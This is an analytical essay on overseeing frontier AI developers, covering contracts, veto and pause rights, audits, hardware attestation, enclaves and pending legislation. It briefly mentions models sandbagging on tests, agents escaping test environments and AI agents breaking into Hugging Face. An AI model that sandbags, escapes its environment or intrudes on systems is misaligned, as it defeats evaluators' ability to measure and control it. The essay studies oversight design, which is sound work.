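| Audit | A fixed date arrives, or reported results conflict | The calendar, or the evaluator if results conflict | An outside auditor gets access at the developer's expense |
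| Veto over release | The developer proposes a release | The developer's own request is the proof | The model stays unreleased without the holder's consent, if necessary by court order |
| Pause | A test score passes an agreed limit, or an agent escapes its test environment | The evaluator, with quick review by an expert | Use of the model stops for a fixed period |
| Publication | A set number of days passes after testing | The calendar | The evaluator publishes, leaving out only what a neutral reviewer agrees is secret |
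| Escrow | The developer becomes insolvent or abandons an agreed duty | The escrow agent, on agreed evidence | The agent hands over records or money |
| Exit | One side gives notice or breaks the agreement | The party leaving, or an arbitrator if the other side denies a breach | The evaluator leaves with its records, its fee and the right to give its reasons |

A veto and a power to pause differ in what happens while people are unsure. A veto keeps the model unreleased until the holder agrees, while a power to pause lets the developer carry on until someone has enough evidence to act. Putting the model's weights in escrow would be risky because it creates another copy that could be stolen. Test records or a cash deposit would be safer to put in escrow.

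The best triggers are easy to prove. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg on venture capital contracts, which often give investors more control if a company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level. Accountants can check both figures. A safety agreement needs something comparable, which many natural ways of writing one fail to provide. Consider this clause:

> If a new model can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the developer shall not release it until the evaluator confirms that the safeguards are adequate.

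Suppose the developer's tests find no such ability, but the evaluator suspects that the tests were poor. The developer's duty begins only if the model really has the ability, so the evaluator must prove this before it can stop the release. It may need more access to do so, and the clause doesn't provide any. A court would hear two sets of experts disagree, and the model might be public for months before it ruled. The parties could also argue about "substantial" and "adequate", and the developer could use the model internally in the meantime. A better version would avoid asking the court what the model can do:

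> Nobody outside the testing team may use a new model until the evaluator has tested it without safeguards for 20 working days and recorded a score below 30% on the agreed test. If either side disputes the score, a named expert shall decide within five working days. The model shall remain in testing until then.

Access logs can show the number of days, and the evaluator records the score. The developer also has to satisfy the condition before it can proceed, so it no longer benefits from delay. But the test score is only a proxy for the danger the parties care about. A dangerous model could score 25% because the evaluator's elicitation was weak or the model was sandbagging, and the clause would then permit its use. The developer might also alter the model on day 21. The parties could require a new test after any important change, but someone would have to decide which changes were important.

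### Formal and real authority

Even an owner or veto holder with undisputed rights may not know how to use them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this problem. Applied to an AI company, the model has an owner with the final say and a developer that proposes projects. Several projects look identical until someone investigates them. At least one would be very bad for the owner and at least one very bad for the developer, so neither wants to pick at random.

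The owner learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the developer with probability *e*. An informed owner chooses her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the developer is informed, it proposes its own favourite, which is worth a fraction *α* of *B* to her on average. The fraction measures how closely the developer's interests match hers. Her expected benefit, before the cost of investigating, is

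*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose the owner is informed in 20% of decisions and the developer in 80%, independently of each other. The owner chooses in the 20% where she is informed. The developer is informed in 80% of the rest, so if the owner approves its proposals, they pass in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all decisions. In the remaining 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, neither knows enough to propose anything, so nothing happens. The developer has real authority in more than three times as many decisions as the owner, although she could overrule it in every one.

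Her approval isn't necessarily careless. If her favourite project is worth 100 and the developer's is worth 60 to her on average, her expected benefit is 20 + 0.64 × 60 = 58.4. If she rejected everything she couldn't assess, she would get only 20.

The example also shows that formal authority may add little. If the developer had the final say, it would choose in 80% of cases and follow the owner's suggestion in the 4% where only she was informed. She would then get 48 + 4 = 52. Her right to overrule is therefore worth only 6.4, because it changes the outcome only when both sides are informed and want different things.

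These probabilities depend on how hard each side investigates. A developer that expects the owner to overrule it has less reason to investigate, and an owner who trusts the developer has less reason to check. In the example, becoming informed raises the owner's expected benefit from 48 to 100, a gain of 52. If the developer's favourite were worth 90 to her rather than 60, the gain would be only 28. Aghion and Tirole show that urgency has a similar effect, because an owner with less time investigates less and is more likely to approve what she is given.

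The argument for approval assumes that the proposal is better than nothing on average, which may not be true of a dangerous AI model. Suppose 95% of the developer's proposals bring the owner 60, but 5% cause a loss of *L*. She should approve without checking only if 0.95 × 60 exceeds 0.05*L*, which means *L* must be below 1,140. But an investor that counts only its own losses may approve a release that is a bad bet for the public.

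Aghion and Tirole suggest in a footnote that when some projects are harmful, an uninformed owner can withhold approval until the developer gives her information that rules the harmful ones out. A veto can therefore get her evidence she could not have found herself. This works only with what they call hard information, which the recipient can verify. If the developer can offer only its opinion that the model is safe, she still has to decide whether to trust the developer.

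### Objections to formal rights

Detailed rights take time and money to negotiate, and the prison contracts show that even elaborate agreements leave important gaps. Experience may make negotiation easier. *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms* examined 52 contracts for joint technology development in telecommunications and microelectronics. Companies that made frequent deals wrote more detailed contracts and were more likely to include penalties, whether or not they were dealing with the same partner. Practice may explain this, though companies with complex projects might also need both more deals and more detail.

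A more theoretical objection is that clever contracts could make ownership unnecessary. Hart describes a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole for making people reveal facts that a court cannot see. Suppose a mine manager claims that her coal costs 100 to produce, and the power plant, which knows the true cost, challenges her, saying it is 60. She pays a large fine to a third party and then gets an offer to supply coal at 80. If the true cost is 60, she will accept, which exposes her lie, and the plant collects the fine. If it is 100, she will refuse, and the plant has to pay a fine for its false challenge. The plant gains only by challenging a lie, so the manager does best to tell the truth.

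Hart knew of no company that used such a scheme, and concluded that people are less rational than the theory requires. VoxEU reports that this challenge led him to set aside residual control in nearly all his recent work. His doubts are a good reason not to treat property rights theory as settled. But the scheme would rarely help an AI evaluator, because it requires both sides to know the disputed fact.

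Formal rights may also make developers secretive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a developer may not want to help the owner become better informed if she can overrule it. If the developer is informed in 80% of cases, it gains from helping her only when her favourite project would give it more than 80% of the benefit of its own. Otherwise it does better to keep quiet and hope that she approves its proposal. A veto can therefore discourage the developer from disclosing what the veto holder needs to know. The developer would have less reason to hide a fault if reporting it led to another week of tests rather than automatic cancellation.

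Milder consequences would also make rights easier to use. Suppose a partner's only remedy is to halt a model at a cost to itself of 50. It will tolerate any problem it expects to cost less. If it could instead restrict one risky feature at a cost of 5, it would have reason to act on much smaller problems. An agreement might delay a release by one day for each day documents are late, restrict access after a failed test, and allow a full pause only for a serious breach. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, which preserves the subordinates' initiative.

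Neutral experts, like the panel Microsoft and OpenAI once planned to use for claims of AGI, can settle technical disputes faster than most courts and with more understanding of the subject. But an expert who sees only the documents each side selects has much the same problem as a judge. The agreement has to give the expert access to the model, its logs and the people who tested it, and neither side alone should be able to choose or dismiss the expert.

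Rights can also influence behavior without being invoked. Williamson draws on the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who saw a contract as a rough framework that partners often depart from but can appeal to if their relationship breaks down. The possibility of going to court limits what each side can threaten. If an evaluator may publish its findings after 30 days, a developer that expects bad publicity has a reason to fix the problem before then. The evaluator might then never need to publish anything damaging, and an outsider could wrongly conclude that the right had no effect. This works only if the developer believes that the evaluator would publish even at the risk of losing access to the next model.

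## The case for independent checks, technical or required by law

An evaluator with the right to publish its findings may decide not to, and the people an unsafe model would harm have no say in that decision. Most of them have no agreement with the developer. Supporters of independent checks see this as the basic weakness of both trust and private contracts, which mainly protect the people who take part in them.

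### Harm to people outside the agreement

Suppose a developer and its investor expect that releasing a model a month early will bring them 100 in total, cost them 20 in repairs and lost customers, and cost other people 300. Even if they share every test result and keep every promise, they will still release the model because together they come out 80 ahead, and greater trust between them would only speed up the decision. Society as a whole ends up 220 worse off.

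Economists call a cost like this an externality. In theory the people at risk could negotiate, perhaps by paying the developer to wait, but most of them don't know they are at risk until something goes wrong. Hugging Face, for example, had no reason to expect a break-in by OpenAI's agents, so it could hardly have bargained over one in advance.

Even a contract that protects outsiders can change without their consent. Microsoft and OpenAI were free to drop their AGI clause because they were the only parties to it. If a developer and an evaluator agreed to delay every model that failed a safety test, they could likewise cancel that agreement the week before a profitable launch, but they could not cancel a delay required by law.

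The law could also leave models unchecked and make developers pay for any harm afterwards. If the partners in the example had to pay the full 300, they would wait. But victims would have to prove which model hurt them and how, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. If the victims recovered only a quarter of their losses, the partners would pay 75 on top of their own 20, and they would still gain 5 by releasing early.

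### Frontier AI auditing

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, start from the same problem, that outsiders bear risks they can barely scrutinise. They propose that independent experts verify what developers claim about safety and security, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The experts would need secure access to non-public material. They would examine the whole company, including its information security and how managers make safety decisions, because a model can do harm while its developer is using it only internally.

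The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to trust the company, using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the second, they see more private information and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth level an auditor could rule out serious deception, but they concede that neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

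Brundage and colleagues want nearly all leading developers to take part in audits because voluntary audits can put careful companies at a competitive disadvantage. A careful developer pays for audits and may lose time to them, while a careless one can make the same safety claims for less. If only careful companies volunteer, the public remains exposed to risks from the others. Brundage and colleagues hope that customers, investors and insurers will reward companies that pass. That may work for a hospital that wants reliable software for itself, but a customer has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is safer for strangers.

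The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Some work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain work if audits became compulsory. People who are not evaluators also support compulsory audits. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

### Proving which model someone tested

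In 2020 Miles Brundage led a report on "verifiable claims", meaning statements by AI developers that outsiders can check. Some of the tools for this are technical, and most rely on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights produces a completely different hash, so the hash can identify the model without revealing its weights.

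Hardware attestation uses a secure chip to certify what software a computer is running. When the computer starts, the chip measures the software being loaded and signs the measurements with a secret key that nobody can extract. If that software also calculates the hash of the model's weights, the chip can sign that too. An outsider then checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the model the evaluator tested.

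A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip, running known software, loaded a specific set of weights. It could strengthen the 20-day testing clause discussed earlier, because changing the weights after the test would change their hash. Producing a signature costs little, and several manufacturers already sell suitable hardware. The larger expense is probably adapting a developer's systems so that every machine serving customers can produce one.

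An enclave is a sealed, encrypted area inside a computer that even the computer's operator can't look into. It goes further by making it possible to run a private test on a private model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that works roughly as follows.

1. The enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect, and creates a public key and a matching secret key.
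2. It sends out the public key with an attestation, so the developer and the evaluator can each confirm that they are dealing with a genuine enclave.
3. The developer encrypts its weights and the evaluator encrypts its test, in such a way that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log.

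The evaluator never receives the weights. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train a model on them. A customer can later use a second enclave to confirm that an answer came from the model that received the published score.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, because the type of enclave they chose could not use the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. It processed 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU without an enclave. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. At those rates, a test of ten million tokens would cost $580 and take one machine about 63 days, while the GPU would finish in 14 hours for $12.

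Much of this cost comes from the ordinary processors. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use, which would be affordable for an occasional audit. Model size may be the harder problem, because the largest models run across many GPUs at once, and the confidential GPUs the paper considers could not yet work together this way.

The team also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model, though a shorter limit on the text it could process contributed to the gap. An enclave can certify that a developer made the compressed model from the uncompressed one, but not that the two behave alike, so an evaluator should be cautious about applying the compressed model's score to the version that customers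 use.

Everyone must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, which in the prototype was Amazon. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. The parties could repeat the audit on chips from different manufacturers to detect a false result from one of them, but the weights could also leak from each additional enclave.

Cryptographic proofs do not require trust in a chip maker. The developer publishes a hash-like commitment to its model's weights. With each output, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and forging one should be practically impossible. According to Schnabl and colleagues, the existing method is orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. If a proof took only a hundred times as long as the answer, proving a ten-second answer would take nearly 17 minutes. For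 now, such proofs are better suited to research and spot checks on small models than to a product with millions of users.

Compute accounting concerns how a developer trained its model. A common estimate of the number of calculations in a training run is

6 × the number of parameters × the number of training tokens,

where the parameters are essentially the weights. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. An inspector can compare this with what the developer's chips could have done. If 40,000 chips each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second for 60 days, the total would be about 8.3 × 10²⁵. The developer would then have to explain the other 2.3 × 10²⁵, which might have gone into failed experiments or into a model it hadn't disclosed.

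Keeping such records takes little effort, but proving that they are complete is difficult. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would check that the snapshots fit the developer's account of its training, and would track chip sales to find undeclared machines. Chip makers would have to cooperate, and probably several governments too. Even complete records would be weak evidence of what a model can do, because a better training method can produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations.

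None of these techniques shows everything a model can do. If an enclave certifies that a model scored 20% on a test of dangerous biology, the certificate identifies the model and the questions, but it can't rule out weak elicitation or sandbagging. When OpenAI assured AISI that it had fixed GPT-5.5's safeguards, attestation could have confirmed which version OpenAI had released. AISI would still have needed to attack that version to find out whether the safeguards worked.

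### Powers in law

Technical proofs help only if the developer agrees to supply them, so many supporters also want legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. The Commission can demand documents and, if these don't settle whether a company is complying, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also make a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model.

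These powers meet the earlier test of a usable right, since the Commission can decide there is a problem and impose a remedy without asking the developer. But the duties apply mainly to models offered on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research. The Act also only recommends that large developers bring in outside evaluators, as NPR notes, so the public depends on how often the Commission chooses to inspect.

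American law has less in force. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits, but only from 2028. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, who would gain some protection against lawsuits in return. AB 1405, from the same session, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on their independence.

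The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on 23 July as a risk-based national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the model in the accounting example would fall below the threshold. The government would license private organisations to verify that developers were adequately reducing catastrophic risks. OpenAI has backed the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

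The bill would also let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify its order. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have milder powers as well, so that it could make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was close. An evaluator whose only remedy is to halt a model has a similar problem.

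The bill is still far from becoming law. The House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It would also leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the July text barred states from adding new duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Trahan published a summary on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month.

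Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump, who has resisted new AI safety rules, can veto what they pass. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that in a discussion on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy campaigner doubted that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year. The head of a technology trade group expected some progress but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

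Trump has preferred a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of protection. Companies are to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

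The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, but outsiders have no way to enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended. A company that intended its controls to do little could therefore pass with weak ones, unless the standards the signatories have agreed to develop together require more.

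The accord may still have some effect. Skipping an outside audit would embarrass a company that had publicly promised one, and the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. But trust that relies on a company avoiding embarrassment is calculative trust, and outsiders may not notice a breach when the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board.

### Can auditors do the job?

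Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see records of how the company allocated its computing power, read its internal decisions and interview its staff. This access would help answer the objection, which opponents of mandatory audits can raise, that an auditor sees mostly what the company chooses to show. If a developer ran 12 safety tests and handed over 10 reports, an auditor with only those reports might never suspect that two were missing. The computing records might show the two unreported runs, and the auditor could then ask the people who ran them.

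Employees can also report evidence that managers have left out, provided they have a safe way to do so. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group ARI criticised the July version of the federal bill for not giving them one. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a state bill that would protect staff who disclose problems. None of these measures would reliably catch a company determined to deceive its auditors. Because the higher assurance levels cannot currently be reached, audits today are better at finding mistakes and careless omissions than organised fraud.

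Skilled auditors are also scarce. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British company that assesses the safety of complex systems, added that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would protect independence but worsen the shortage at first, because some of the best-qualified people would have to wait before they could audit. Small specialist auditors could ease the shortage a little by pooling their staff for large audits.

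Audits also tend to be less independent when the company chooses and pays its auditor, a problem that Utah's lawmakers are considering, according to Keith. An evaluator that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues call for other ways of paying auditors and for a body that would audit them and could withdraw their accreditation, similar to the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. Rep. Lori Trahan's office explained that a June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let CAISI revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. But the draft would also have made verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, removing one reason to be thorough.

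Access creates risks, because anyone who can copy a model's weights might leak them or have them stolen. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and the security experts they hire to break into their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest using the same precautions, such as letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An enclave would protect the weights better, but it would return only one result, from a test the evaluator wrote in advance. Good testers change their approach when a model does something odd, so an audit would probably need both the enclave and some supervised work with the model.

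The most common complaint is that the law can't keep up with AI. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a proposal that would stop states from making certain rules of their own for that long. Fathom replies that a law can set a goal, such as adequate protection against catastrophe, without prescribing a particular test, and can license several verifiers that compete to find better methods. Developers might favour whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy, so the government would have to watch for lenient ones and be willing to close them down.

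Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group in Keith's account, thinks lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure and which standards apply. He has a point, since even people who practise the science consider it weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model will behave in other settings. But even before the science improves, a law can require a company to keep its test records, give inspectors access and report serious incidents, and a court can tell whether the company has done so.

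Even a well-designed audit can soon go out of date, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as management at regular intervals, start a new review after every major release or serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing systems automatically. A yearly audit, which Illinois has chosen, suits the slow-changing matters. If a developer released a new model a month after its audit, nobody would have to examine that model for another 11 months unless the law also required a review after each release.

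## Do contracts weaken trust or strengthen it? Studies of business alliances

Few of the audit laws are in force yet, so AI developers and their partners still depend mainly on contracts and trust. Many researchers think the two work best together, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Others think each replaces the other, so partners who trust each other have little need for a detailed contract, and asking for one can damage that trust. Similarly, participants in Malhotra and Murnighan's experiments stopped passing money once a binding contract was removed.

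An evaluator negotiating with a developer has to judge whether contracts weaken or strengthen trust. If they weaken it, demanding a penalty for late documents may discourage the informal remarks from engineers that the evaluator values most, but if they strengthen it, the evaluator can demand the penalty and still expect to hear those remarks. AI partnerships are too few and too new for a statistical test, but researchers have studied tens of thousands of relationships between ordinary companies. Many of these are strategic alliances, in which separate companies pool resources for a shared project.

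### What "better together" means

Researchers who call contracts and trust "complements" may mean that companies with detailed contracts also tend to trust their partners, or that each makes the other more effective. These claims need different evidence. Suppose partnerships with neither a detailed contract nor much trust score 40 out of 100 for performance, and that either one alone raises the score to 60. Performance with both can then be written as

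performance = 40 + 20*C* + 20*T* + *kCT*,

where *C* is 1 if there is a detailed contract, *T* is 1 if there is trust, and both are otherwise 0. If *k* is 10, partnerships with both score 90, and each ingredient adds more when the other is present. If *k* is −10, they score only 70. Contracts and trust are then partial substitutes, because each adds 20 alone but only 10 on top of the other. Partners still do best with both, so that fact alone can't settle the dispute.

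### Evidence that they strengthen each other

*Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (Poppo and Zenger, 2002) used survey data on companies' dealings in information services to compare contracts with "relational governance", which means managing a partnership through trust and shared norms, such as openness with information. The results support both meanings of "complements". Managers who wrote more customised contracts also tended to use more relational governance, and the combination helped them improve performance. The study also found that different factors led companies to choose contracts and relational governance, which makes it somewhat less likely that a single hidden cause, such as high stakes, explains why the two appear together.

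Managers may describe their contracts inaccurately in a survey. *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms* avoided this problem by coding the contract terms themselves. It found that frequent dealmakers wrote more detailed contracts, whereas Gulati found that repeat partners used less shared equity. These findings seem to conflict, but they could both be true if familiar partners give up joint ownership, which is expensive, and keep a detailed contract. However, the extra detail didn't depend on dealing with the same partner, so it is weak evidence about trust.

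The meta-analysis *Revisiting the interplay between contractual and relational governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) combined 149 studies of 33,051 relationships between organisations. Relationships that made more use of contracts tended to have more trust and stronger shared norms. Contracts, trust and norms together improved satisfaction and performance and reduced opportunism. Cao and Lumineau consider this strong evidence that contracts and trust complement each other.

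A positive link in so large a sample can still be weak. A correlation measures such a link on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear link. In a simple survey of 33,051 relationships, even a correlation of 0.02 would stand out from chance. If the correlation between contract detail and trust were 0.3, contract detail would account for 0.3² = 9% of the variation in trust. About 60% of partnerships with above-median contract detail would also have above-median trust, compared with 50% if there were no link. That would be enough to reject the idea that detailed contracts usually go with distrust, but a particular evaluator could learn little from it about its own developer.

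The links also varied with the institutions around the companies, the type and length of their relationship, and how researchers measured contracts. An average across these settings may not apply to AI developers and evaluators.

### Evidence that one can replace the other

*Hybrid Relational-Contractual Governance for Business Process Outsourcing* (Rai, Keil and colleagues, 2012) studied 335 ventures in which a client paid another company to run some of its business processes. Contracts and relationships both helped explain the client's satisfaction, and relationships mattered more. But elements of the two acted as substitutes, which corresponds to a negative *k*. The contract added less to a client's satisfaction when the client already trusted its supplier.

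Combining contracts with trust might even do harm if it gives partners two conflicting ideas of what is fair. Møller Larsen and Lyngsie (2017), in *Ambiguous Adaptation*, give the example of a supplier whose labour costs rise unexpectedly. The supplier thinks a good partner would share the burden, the client points to the price in the contract, and both feel entitled to get their way. Møller Larsen and Lyngsie therefore predicted that more long contracts would end early when companies also invested in the relationship.

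They tested this with survey data from 170 companies that provided outsourced services such as software and call centres. The companies estimated how many of their first contracts with clients had ended early (4% on average) and described what they did to build long-term relationships. Companies with longer contracts had fewer early endings, and so did companies that did more relationship-building. In the abstract, the researchers argue that combining the two makes an early ending more likely, but their detailed results don't support this. Relationship-building was associated with fewer early endings when contracts were short and made no difference when they were longer than the average of about two years. Møller Larsen and Lyngsie themselves call adding relationship-building to longer contracts "inconsequential rather than detrimental".

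Even this milder result is uncertain. The measure counted all activities equally, so a company that assigned a senior executive to a client scored lower than one that held regular business reviews and gave tours of its facilities. Companies may also have worked hardest on relationships that were already failing. The study left out open-ended strategic alliances. In safety work, an early ending isn't always a bad result, since an evaluator that resigns because a developer is withholding documents may protect the public better than one that stays.

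### Two kinds of uncertainty

Contracts and trust may each suit different conditions. *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances* (Krishnan, Geyskens and Steenkamp, 2016) is a meta-analysis of how well each worked under two kinds of uncertainty. It covers more than two decades of research, with over 15,000 alliances in 82 independent samples.

Behavioural uncertainty arises because a partner may hide, disguise or distort information. For example, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a developer has handed over all its test results. Environmental uncertainty is the difficulty of predicting changes outside the partners' control, such as a new technology or a rival's product. It can cause trouble even between honest partners, because they may react to the same change in incompatible ways.

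Krishnan and colleagues use "contracts" to mean extensive written terms backed by legal or private penalties. They use "trust" to mean each side's expectation that the other will serve its interests or at least not harm them. They focus on trust in a partner's integrity and benevolence, which is close to goodwill trust. The table shows their results for the four combinations of high and low uncertainty, with AI examples added for illustration.

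| Partner's conduct | Outside conditions | Effect of contracts | Effect of trust | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to judge | Stable | Harm performance | Below its best | A customer runs a standard test on an old model that it can download |
| Easy to judge | Unpredictable | At their best | Below its best | A government institute with full access to a developer's logs tests each new model |
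| Hard to judge | Stable | Below their best, though adding trust may help | At its best | An evaluator relies on a developer's account of how it handled past incidents |
| Hard to judge | Unpredictable | Harm performance | Loses much of its usefulness | An evaluator gets a few days with an unreleased model through the developer's own interface |

A detailed contract probably does harm when both uncertainties are low. The partners pay to negotiate and monitor it but have little to guard against, which the manufacturers Macaulay studied seem to have understood.

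Contracts work best when a partner's conduct is fairly easy to judge but conditions are changing. Krishnan and colleagues argue that a contract then gives the partners an agreed way to exchange information and respond together. Each can also see whether the other is complying, so the contract's penalties have some deterrent effect.

Trust is most useful in the opposite situation, when conditions are stable but a partner's conduct is hard to judge. A contract is hard to enforce against behaviour nobody can see, so the partner's character matters more. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that companies with this problem use trust alongside their contracts, because trust may make the contracts more effective. In this situation, their results favour the view that trust and contracts strengthen each other.

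Contracts and trust both work poorly when conduct is hard to judge and conditions are unpredictable. A contract is likely to miss important events, and a partner whose actions are hidden can exploit the gaps. Trust may weaken because any change of plan could be either a real response to events or an excuse. Suppose a developer tells an evaluator that a rival's launch has forced it to cut testing from three weeks to one. Even an evaluator that has trusted the developer for years may start to suspect that it is trying to avoid a damaging result.

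Other research suggests that these conditions matter. In *When Does Trust Matter to Alliance Performance?* (2006), SFU Business reported on an earlier study by Krishnan and colleagues of 126 alliances between Indian companies and foreign partners. Krishnan called trust "a double-edged sword" that could improve or hamper performance. Abdi and Aulakh (2016), in *Locus of Uncertainty and the Relationship Between Contractual and Relational Governance*, argue that environmental uncertainty makes contracts and relationships more likely to replace each other in cross-border partnerships.

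Krishnan and colleagues suggest common ownership as a possible option for partners facing high uncertainty of both kinds, but their data on alliances couldn't show whether the same companies would have done better after a merger. An earlier meta-analysis, *Make, Buy, or Ally*, by Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar, strongly supported the predictions of Williamson's transaction cost theory about when companies do work themselves rather than buy it. Like most tests of the theory, though, it examined only what companies choose, not how well those choices turn out.

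### Where AI partnerships fit

Testing just before release comes closest to the worst combination. AISI couldn't properly check OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5, so it faced high behavioural uncertainty. Conditions are also changing quickly, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Other promises within the same partnership are much easier to check. An evaluator knows whether the developer gave it access on the agreed day, even if it can't know whether the developer withheld a test result. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models, each could see how the other's model answered. So it makes more sense to sort each promise into one of the four combinations than to put all AI collaboration in one of them. A contract suits the promise about the access date, but the promise about test results also needs some other protection.

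Uncertainty about what a model can do fits neither of Krishnan and colleagues' two categories. It isn't only behavioural, because even an honest developer can be mistaken, and it isn't external, because the model is what the partners are working on. If the model is sandbagging, the danger comes from the model itself, which is neither a partner nor an outside event, so we can't infer from the two categories how contracts or trust would perform.

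Common ownership is a poor remedy in most of these partnerships. An evaluator that shared an owner with the developer it tests would lose its independence, and if two rival laboratories merged, there would be one fewer organisation able to check the others. An investor has a better case for taking over a developer, though it would still have to find skilled testers.

Partners can try to reduce the uncertainty instead. Access to logs and staff makes a developer's conduct easier to judge, and hardware attestation can show which model it is running. If these measures work well enough, the partnership moves towards the combination in which contracts perform best, even though AI keeps changing quickly. This is a more promising use of Krishnan and colleagues' results than a merger, but it goes beyond their evidence because they compared different alliances, and one that has always been open may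 differ in many ways from one that has just opened its records.

### How much the studies can prove

Much of this research relies on surveys, and a manager who feels good about a partnership may rate the partner's honesty, the contract and the results highly. The answers would then be correlated even if none of these things caused the others. Success can also create trust, and problems can lead partners to turn to the contract, so cause and effect may run in the opposite direction from what researchers assume.

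Surveys can also miss partnerships that have already failed. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 partnerships that rely on trust alone collapse within a year, compared with 10 of 100 that have detailed contracts. The survivors score an average of 80 with trust alone and 70 with contracts, so a survey of survivors would make trust alone look better. If the collapsed partnerships count as zero, the averages become 48 and 63, and contracts look better.

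In *Shadow of the contract*, Lumineau and Malhotra (2011) studied more than 150,000 pages of documents from 102 business disputes. They found that the amount of detail in a contract affected how the companies tried to settle their dispute, and that different approaches had different costs. These records don't depend on managers' answers to a questionnaire. But every company in the sample ended up in a dispute, so the records can't show how often a good contract prevented one.

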